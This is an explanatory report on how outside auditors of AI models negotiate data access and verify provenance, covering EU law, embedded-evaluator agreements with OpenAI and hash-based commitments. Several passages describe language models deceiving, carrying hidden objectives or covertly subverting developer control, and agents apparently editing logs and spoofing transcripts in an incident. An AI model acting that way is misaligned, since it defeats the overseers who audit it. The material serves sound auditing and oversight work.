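Because Guess and colleagues assigned users to the two feeds at random, the comparison is valid for those three months. But readers probably wanted to know about the ordinary algorithm, whose effects the experiment couldn't isolate. It's also unclear how much the emergency measures changed the findings on political attitudes, as opposed to the findings on what people saw. The company changed the baseline by changing its product during the test, which didn't require altering any data. An auditor of an AI model can ask the developer for a dated list of every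 change to the model, its instructions and its filters during the audit, and report the relevant changes alongside the result.

### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders legal rights to platforms' data, so access no longer depends entirely on a company's willingness to share it. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

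#### The auditor's right to data

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must state in the report anything they couldn't examine and why. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations.

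These terms are much stronger than those in Local Law 144 or in the private contracts under which most AI auditors work. The company still chooses the auditor, and before the audit begins it must give the auditor its own benchmarks for compliance and a description of its internal controls. This saves time, but an auditor who adopts those benchmarks without question checks the company against a standard the company wrote. The risk is greatest where the law is vague, as in the duty to reduce "systemic risks" to elections or public health.

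The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. They were cautious and open about this, but it left gaps where an independent opinion would have been most useful. A reader who counts only the positive opinions will miss these gaps.

#### What researchers can ask for

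Article 40 sets different rules for researchers' access to public and internal data. A company must give qualifying researchers who study systemic risks in the EU access to data that anyone can see on its platform, such as public posts and their view counts. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

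Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The rules require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold. This partly addresses the problem Wagner described in the Meta studies, but companies still write the overviews themselves and could leave things out.

#### Enforcement

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. In October 2025, it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies could contest the findings before any final decision.

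In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three reasons was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting it themselves. The other two concerned its paid verification badges and its advertising archive. The decision came almost two years after the Commission opened the case. An AI auditor with a similar legal right would probably need a faster remedy, because a developer may replace a model several times in two years.

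## Negotiating access so that auditors can use their own data

Platform auditors in the EU have a legal right to data, but auditors of AI models usually have only the access that the developer agreed to in a contract. They therefore need to ask for access before signing. Seven contract terms largely determine whether auditors can work with data that the developer didn't choose.

| Term | What the auditor should ask for |
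|---|---|
| Own inputs | The right to run any prompts, with the same model version and settings as in the developer's tests, and a promise that the developer won't train on them |
| Activations | Activations for those inputs, at layers the auditor picks |
| Training data | The right to search it, or a promise that the developer will run the auditor's searches |
| Transcripts | A full index to sample from, including runs the developer considers faulty |
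| Time | A number of working days, counted from the day the access works |
| Further requests | A deadline for each answer and a written reason for each refusal |
| Publication | A closed list of what the developer may redact, and the right to publish what it redacted or refused |

Few developers will grant all seven, and which ones matter most depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Trading access for data and computing power

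Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, number of queries and size of the auditing network can substitute for one another. For each of three audit tasks, they looked for different combinations of the three that gave the same score. Where these exist, an auditor can accept less of one in return for more of another.

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

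The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditing network between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller auditing networks. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access is expected, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor checking a lender's model for this kind of bias would lose relatively little by giving up activations in exchange for more queries.

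The second task was to detect swapped answers, where the developer reports the model's response to a different input. To make the swaps hard to notice, the researchers chose, for each query, the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A lender doing this might be asked about an applicant its model rejects and report the model's approval of a nearly identical applicant.

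With only the final answer, the auditing network did no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Approved" is a plausible answer for either applicant, so more answers don't help. On average, adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. These classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the gains may be quite different for a language model. But an auditor who can't rule out swapped answers should insist on activations, or on access to the model that doesn't go through the developer.

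The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a model judged whether a statement was true and was sometimes instructed to deceive. The auditing network received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows its AUROC with different amounts of access and data.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
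|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Results were therefore slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC on average, so an auditor who has one layer has little reason to negotiate for more, at least for this task. But the models differed a lot. Using only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and only Mistral's results kept improving with deeper layers. An agreement that worked well for one model may therefore give the auditor too little for another.

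All of these scores are for the kind of lie in the training examples. Even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. For Llama and Mistral, the score was close to 0.5 when the model lied by changing a multiple-choice answer after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. Performance on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, probably because the auditing network was learning details specific to instructed lies.

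A developer may refuse access to activations and offer more data instead. If the extra 2,000 transcripts are of the same kind as the first 1,000, training on them may make the auditor's detector slightly worse at recognising other kinds of lie. The right to add examples of a second kind of lie is probably more useful to the auditor than the extra transcripts.

Some of the researchers' comparisons show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic. On the other hand, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The researchers conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, rather than access alone.

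### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared how human auditors performed with different levels of access. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting reward models' biases, which the later tests with AI agents also used. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

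This result, often cited as evidence for white-box access, shows that skilled auditors can miss something important when they have only the outputs. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't establish which one it needed. The training data included documents that described the biases, so a good text search could have been enough. The sample was also very small, with four teams and one model.

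The auditing game supports asking to search the training data at least as strongly as it supports asking to see activations. Developers may find a search easier to accept, since they can run the auditor's search terms themselves and return only the matching passages. In that case, the auditor should include a few terms that are certain to appear in the data, to check that the search covers all of it.

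Black-box access also varies. The text-only tool that did well in the AuditBench experiments has to write the opening of the model's reply, which an ordinary customer account may not allow. An auditor who can't get activations should still ask to set the system prompt, write the opening of the reply, and turn off any filters that change the output.

### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for controlling the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving these evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such a pledge first and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September.

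That month, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. An outsider could hardly study that question with only a public model and a set of prompts, because the answer depends on how the company works.

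The version of the model that auditors can test also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. By that argument, an auditor whose agreement allowed unlimited prompts, but only on the final version, would have missed them.

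OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them had not done this kind of work inside OpenAI before: Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

| Organisation | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
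| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and safety documents |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |

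#### Who chooses the data

METR has the most control over which transcripts it examines. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR would set its own priorities within that run, sample from the records and revise its searches as it learns more. It could therefore test from the start whether a set of transcripts is complete, which the Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to do. Its findings will apply only to that run, though the largest run is a sensible choice.

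Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can use "some of our own tooling and evaluations on the available models". This is the clearest promise in any of the announcements that an auditor can bring its own material, but the words "some" and "available" limit it. Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's tests, which is reasonable for an audit of those tests, but it needs to run other tests to find out what OpenAI's tests miss.

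Goodfire's agreement is the only one expressly built around model internals, and the least like an audit. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it helps outsiders less in checking OpenAI's claims about them.

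#### Who decides on further access

Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Publishing refusals does a developer no harm if it has good reasons for them. It also helps readers distinguish an auditor who looked for something and didn't find it from one who couldn't look. A slow answer can also limit an audit. Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, or about 28 working days excluding Christmas and New Year's Day. If OpenAI took two weeks to consider a request, even a yes might come too late to be useful. An agreement can prevent this by setting a deadline of a few days for answers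 and extending the audit if the developer misses it.

#### What the evaluators can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove non-public information from their reports. For Apollo, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations may tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research considers it essential that the agreement lets it explain its conditions and limits.

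Transluce accepted a stricter limit on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of these, but it can't publish any results about them. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model, so if Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, the public would not learn of it from the report. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret. A compromise would be to let the auditor publish the type and severity of a problem without describing the model. The board committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will still receive Transluce's complete findings.

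Apollo's agreement also restricts publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees. Either OpenAI must formally attest that the information is true, or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team dropped 28 of 40 test runs. If Apollo found the missing runs in the logs, it could publish this without OpenAI's attestation. If it had no access to the logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

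The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and financial auditors don't rely on interviews alone either. But the rule makes access to records more important, because without records OpenAI decides which of its employees' statements the public can read. An auditor who accepts this kind of rule should ask for read access to the logs in the same contract.

#### Who the evaluators can talk to

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Screening is understandable, but the contract should limit the grounds for rejection to those three and let the auditor report how many people the developer rejected. Otherwise, the developer could exclude its most persistent critics.

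Apollo's evaluators also have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

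Employees are often the only people who know that a dataset exists. Wagner saw the same problem in the Meta studies, where academics could request only data they knew about. An employee may well decide not to mention a missing dataset if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand. One remedy is to let employees tell the auditor where to look through a channel that bars the auditor from quoting them.

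#### Apollo's complaint

The pilot with Apollo was in dispute within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI understood the entire assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed at what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

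The announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The plural supports Apollo's reading, while Chen's word "initial" suggests OpenAI may have planned to widen access later. "Selected" leaves open who chooses the models and checkpoints and how many, so both sides could sincerely believe they are keeping to the agreement.

Whoever is right, the narrower access would not be enough to assess all four claims Apollo planned to examine: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from part of one model's training might support the first claim, but only for that part. They can't support the third, which concerns what models did after training. Nightingale also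 concluded that the access offered was insufficient to assess these claims.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The access is much less than Altman promised in September, though OpenAI's description is fair for a pilot and no law required it to let anyone in.

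Auditors can avoid part of this dispute by attaching a table to the contract. Each row lists a claim and the models, training stages, dates and records they need to test it. If the developer later withdraws a record, both sides can see which claim the auditor has to drop.

### Standards that an auditor can cite

A request is easier to defend if it comes from a published standard. A few such standards now exist, though none is as detailed as the rules for financial audits.

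AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. An evaluator can use AEF-1 to document its conditions without meeting the minimum, so readers of a report that cites AEF-1 should check which conditions the evaluator had.

Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They consider access to the model, information about it, and the time available separately. Their lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, the middle level gray-box access with substantial information, and the highest level white-box access with comprehensive information. These distinctions help in a negotiation because an offer can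 be generous in one respect and poor in another. For example, Transluce can read a model's raw reasoning but has only six weeks. None of the levels specifies who chooses the inputs, so an agreement has to settle that separately.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has more force because developers, who sign it voluntarily, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.4 calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, which can include its activations, and adequate information, which can include training data, test sets and earlier results. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluations, except for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite early efforts.

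"Adequate" is open to dispute, but the appendix names activations, training data and test sets, so a developer that has signed the Code can't easily dismiss a request for them as unusual. Under the Code's rules on monitoring models after release, developers should not train on outside evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. An auditor with a reserve set should copy that promise into the contract, whichever part of the Code applies.

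### Objections from developers

Developers resist giving auditors access mainly to protect trade secrets, security and privacy. An auditor who has prepared an answer to each concern will usually get more access than one who asks for everything.

Activations and training data can reveal how a company built its model, but the auditor can often ask for less than the developer fears. In the lie detection experiments, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers, and the auditing network still did very well. A developer could return 256 such numbers for each of the auditor's inputs without sharing any weights. The auditor couldn't use them for activation patching or to train an autoencoder, so this works only if the auditor knows in advance what kind of finding to test.

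A developer may also worry that an evaluator will later work for a competitor. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Auditors have good reason to accept such terms, since a conflict of interest would damage their credibility too.

Security is the hardest objection to answer, because stolen weights can't be recovered. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can already use ordinary access to extract training data, train copies of a model and work out some of its characteristics. But a few named people on the company's premises, with every query recorded, are much easier to watch than millions of customers. This weakens the argument that such attacks justify refusing anyone further access.

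OpenAI has Transluce work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. This protects the model but puts the auditor's prompts on the developer's machines, so the auditor should hold some of its reserved prompts back for a later audit. Secure enclaves, which run computations that neither side can inspect, may eventually protect both the model and the prompts.

Transcripts of real conversations contain personal details that users didn't mean to share with an auditor. For some questions, the developer can use conversations from people who agreed to share them, as Anthropic did when it measured test awareness. These people may not be typical, so the auditor should ask how they differ from other users. The developer can also run the auditor's code on all conversations and return only totals, but then the auditor can't read the cases behind a surprising number. To help with this, someone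 at the company could remove personal details from a small sample of conversations and give it to the auditor with a note of what they removed.

If the developer still refuses, the auditor can ask for a substitute, but should first check that it can be used to answer the same question. More queries can largely replace activations for studying average outputs, but not for determining whether the outputs are genuine.

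### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

Deep access can also reduce an auditor's independence, a worry Aswad raised in *Just Security* in October 2026. Auditors who work in a company's offices for months get to know its staff and may come to see problems the way the staff do. They also depend on the company for their next visit. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it is still negotiating the larger assessment. METR admitted to a similar pressure after the Hugging Face investigation.

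Money is easier to control. Transluce isn't accepting any payment from OpenAI for the pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work. Goodfire's position is more complicated because, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings would still want to know about the offer.

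Apollo's complaint is some evidence against the worry, since its evaluators publicly criticised their host at the start of a four-month stay, even though they had worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies. But OpenAI's reaction shows that such criticism can be risky, and a smaller organisation with fewer other clients might have said nothing.

Auditors can reduce the risk by splitting into two teams. One collects evidence inside the developer, and the other, which has never worked there and doesn't need to, reviews the conclusions. The second team can also run its own prompts on the released model, which requires no agreement with the developer. If the teams get different results on the same behaviour, they should compare their inputs before either publishes.

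## Recording and proving where audit data came from

An auditor who gets data through a contract also needs to know the data's history. A provenance record is a short document, kept with a dataset, that describes where the data came from and what anyone has done to it since. The input table from the start of the audit has one row per input, and each provenance record gives the details for one row.

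Suppose a developer gives an auditor 1,000 transcripts of its own staff using a coding agent, so that the auditor can test a deception detector. The record might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source population | Everything the data could have come from | 84,000 staff sessions with the agent, 1 to 31 August 2026 |
| Selection rule | How someone picked the data from that population | 1,200 sessions drawn at random by a script, which is attached |
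| Exclusions and reasons | What someone then removed, and why | 150 sessions with customer data, and 50 that the logging system cut short |
| Edits | Changes to the remaining data | Placeholders replace names and email addresses in 310 transcripts |
| Labeller | Who or what assigned the labels | An AI judge labelled all 1,000, and an employee checked 100 and changed 6 |
| Dates | When each step happened | Drawn 3 September, labelled 10 September, sent 14 September |
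| Use in training | Whether the model or any tool has learned from the data | The model has not, but the developer set the detector's threshold on 200 of the transcripts |

Most of these entries lead to a question or a change of plan. The detector was developed using 200 of the transcripts, so the auditor should test it on the other 800. If the auditor reruns the transcripts to collect activations, the placeholders could affect those activations, because a model that reads "[NAME]" may treat the text as a test.

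The 50 incomplete sessions are the most worrying entry because logging may fail more often when an agent does something unusual, such as running for many hours. If 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contain deception, the rate is 2%, but if all 50 incomplete ones do too, it is 70 in 1,050, or 6.7%. The auditor can ask for the incomplete transcripts as they are.

The selection rule is the easiest field to fill in badly. It should be specific enough that someone else could apply it to the same population and get the same transcripts. "A representative sample" is too vague for that. If nobody remembers how a colleague chose the data two years ago, the entry should be "unknown", as in the input table.

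### What the law requires

Few laws require a developer to keep a record like this for the data it gives an auditor. Most rules about the origin of data concern training data, and the ones that mention test data rarely let outsiders see where it came from.

| Rules | Training data | Test data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | Duty to manage origin and labelling, but less to document | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
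| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Type, provenance and curation | The same | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | A standard form for the above | The same form, plus random samples from safety evaluations | Voluntary, since 2025 |
| California, AB 2013 | Public summary of datasets | Included, because the law counts testing as training | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing on provenance | Summary of risk assessments, nothing on provenance | Since 1 January 2026 |
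| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing on provenance | Similar to SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 |

#### The EU AI Act

The Act is strictest about high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires their developers to have suitable practices for the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of training, validation and testing data. Under *Annex IV*, also on the European Commission's site, the developer must document the provenance of its training data and how it obtained and selected the data. For test data, the annex requires only the "main characteristics", along with test logs and reports that the responsible people have signed and dated. A developer could therefore complete the test data documentation without explaining how it picked the test cases, although a regulator could still ask about this under Article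 10.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The duties will apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Large language models, which AI auditors mostly examine, usually come under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules already apply. On paper, the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires developers of these models to document the type and provenance of the data used for training, testing and validation.

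Outside auditors get little from it, for two reasons. The first is that they have no right to see the documentation. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that developers can use to comply. The form has a field for how the developer obtained and selected its training, testing and validation data, with a recommended length of 300 words in total. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can get this answer, and they must state the legal basis for their request. The developer must keep old versions of the form for ten years. An auditor can ask for the form in the contract, and a developer that has already filled it in can't easily object that the work would take too long.

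The second reason is that "testing data" may not include the data an auditor uses. The Act defines it as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before release, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 10* shows. A held-out set of exam questions clearly fits that definition. It's doubtful whether the definition covers a scenario designed to provoke deception, and it almost certainly doesn't cover the text that a developer searched to name a feature.

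The Code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes closer to auditors' needs. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must report to the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The developer draws these samples itself, and five reveal very little. If a model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts, five random ones will all look fine 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so it is important that the AI Office can ask for more.

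Public disclosure covers only training data. Developers must publish a summary of this data on a mandatory template, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the summary as high-level information.

#### California and New York

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used for training, including the sources or owners, any cleaning or modification, and when the data was collected. The law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer. Read literally, it is the only law in the table that requires developers to say publicly where test data came from. But the law asks only for a high-level summary, so a company could comply with a few general sentences that cover training and test data together.

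SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, requires developers of the largest models to publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If they redact something, they must keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to say where the test cases came from, though lying about it might break the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

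The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, so an auditor who wants to rely on the replication duty should check whether the amended text still includes it. Even the original wording concerned the testing procedure, which a developer could describe fully without saying how it chose the test cases.

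None of these laws expressly requires a developer to record which transcripts it left out of a set prepared for an auditor, who labelled a detector's honest controls, or what text an autoencoder was trained on. For now, an auditor can get these facts only through the contract.

### How much documentation exists in practice

Even public benchmarks often come with little documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checked each benchmark's documentation for 28 fields, such as data source and annotation method. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields.

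This probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Most of the descriptive fields come from cards that software compiles from a benchmark's paper and online repository. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark has none, however good its paper is. Among benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. But the software counts a field as filled even if the entry leaves out something important.

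The figures on test settings reflect worse on developers. In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the maximum output length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published a result. For these, the outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

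Reuel and colleagues also report on provenance, but they use the word to mean who published a score and whether that party built the model. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. In one case, a Llama 3.2 model scored 20.9% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Some of these gaps may not be real, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77% of the time in a manual check.

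One field on the list is a link to a plan registered before the test, which could help a reader see whether someone dropped inconvenient items afterwards. That field was empty for every benchmark. A private set of transcripts that a developer assembles for one audit has no published paper describing it, so its documentation is likely to be even less complete, though nobody seems to have measured this.

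### Committing to the data before anyone picks a sample

A provenance record is only a statement by the developer. A commitment lets the auditor confirm part of it, namely that the data hasn't changed since a certain date and that the developer didn't choose which items the auditor reads.

#### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a transcript without revealing the transcript, and can't later substitute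 another one.

Hashing alone does not hide a short or predictable entry. If an entry contains only the word "honest" or "deceptive", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the string only when it opens the entry.

Publishing a separate hash for each of a million transcripts would be clumsy, and a single hash of the whole collection would force the developer to reveal everything in order to prove anything. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, solves both problems by hashing the hashes in pairs. With four transcripts, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings:

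h₁ = H(transcript 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(a ‖ b)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that transcript 3 was in the collection, it hands over transcript 3, h₄ and a. The auditor hashes the transcript to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and checks that the result equals the published root. The auditor learns nothing about the other three transcripts. For a million transcripts, the proof needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

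#### Opening entries at random

The full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer makes an index of every transcript in the source population, numbers the entries, and publishes the root and the total number of entries.
2. After that, a random seed appears that neither side could have predicted. The two sides can agree beforehand to use the number that a public service will release at a stated time. NIST, for example, has run a service that publishes a new random number every minute.
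3. Both sides put the seed into the same public program, which turns it into a list of, say, 300 entry numbers.
4. The developer opens those 300 entries, with the hashes needed to check them.
5. The auditor recomputes the root for each one. An entry that doesn't match, or that the developer won't open, counts as a failure and goes into the report.

The developer must publish the root before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it could rearrange the index so that the program picked harmless transcripts. If the auditor chose the numbers, the developer might worry that someone had told the auditor which entries to pick, making 300 bad transcripts look typical.

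The chance that the sample includes at least one entry of a certain kind depends on the share f of such entries in the index and the number k that the developer opens:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of transcripts show the agent deceiving someone, 300 openings will include at least one about 95% of the time. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. The same calculation applies to entries that the developer has altered since publishing the root, so the openings would probably miss a handful of altered transcripts in a large index.

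#### Entries left out beforehand

Suppose a developer has 50,000 transcripts, and 500 of them show deception. It deletes those 500, builds the tree from the other 49,500 and publishes the root. Every entry the auditor requests will match, and the auditor will find no deception. The auditor also can't use a commitment to detect edits or false labels from before its date. An auditor who reports that "all 300 entries matched the published commitment" should add when the developer made the commitment and what could have happened before then.

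The best remedy is to commit early and routinely. A developer could add each transcript to the tree as the logging system records it and publish a new root every night. It would then have to decide the same day which transcripts to leave out, long before it knew what an auditor would look for. Publicly trusted web certificates already depend on a similar system, in which independent parties watch public logs built as Merkle trees. The auditor still needs a second record of the same activity for the first day's entries and for anything that never reached the log.

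Nightly roots could have helped after the Hugging Face attack, because the agents could probably edit their message board before OpenAI copied it. Earlier roots, stored where the agents couldn't edit them, would have shown whether any message had changed since the night it first appeared in the log. The roots would not have exposed the spoofed transcripts, which were already false when the agents produced them.

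Commitments take little computing time. A single processor can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so it can hash a terabyte of transcripts in less than half an hour. Keeping the transcripts is harder, because customers can ask the developer to delete their conversations, and the developer then can't produce them for the auditor to check against the commitment. The contract should specify how to treat deletions. For example, the developer could log the date and reason for each one, and the auditor could report how many of the selected entries had been deleted.

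The developer should also publish one root in one agreed place. Otherwise it could deposit several versions with different people and later point to the most convenient one.

Auditors can also commit to a test by publishing a hash of its questions, scoring rule and threshold before the first run. They can then show that none of these changed after the results came in. The EU's documentation form already suggests a secure hash as evidence of a model's authenticity where the developer distributes the model as a file, so the idea should be familiar to compliance staff. The form has no field for a hash of test data.

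### Testing when both the model and the test data stay secret

A commitment shows that data hasn't changed, but running a test still requires bringing the model and the test data together. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", which protects both the developer's weights and the evaluator's held-out questions. They found that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular, which is a problem for any auditor with a reserve set.

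Developers' security concerns also limit audits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, describes developers who restrict access for this reason and evaluators who then lack the information to do their work. It lists seven kinds of risk, from model theft to credentials that keep working after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, but the participating evaluators had their own reasons to want the problem solved.

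#### Secure enclaves

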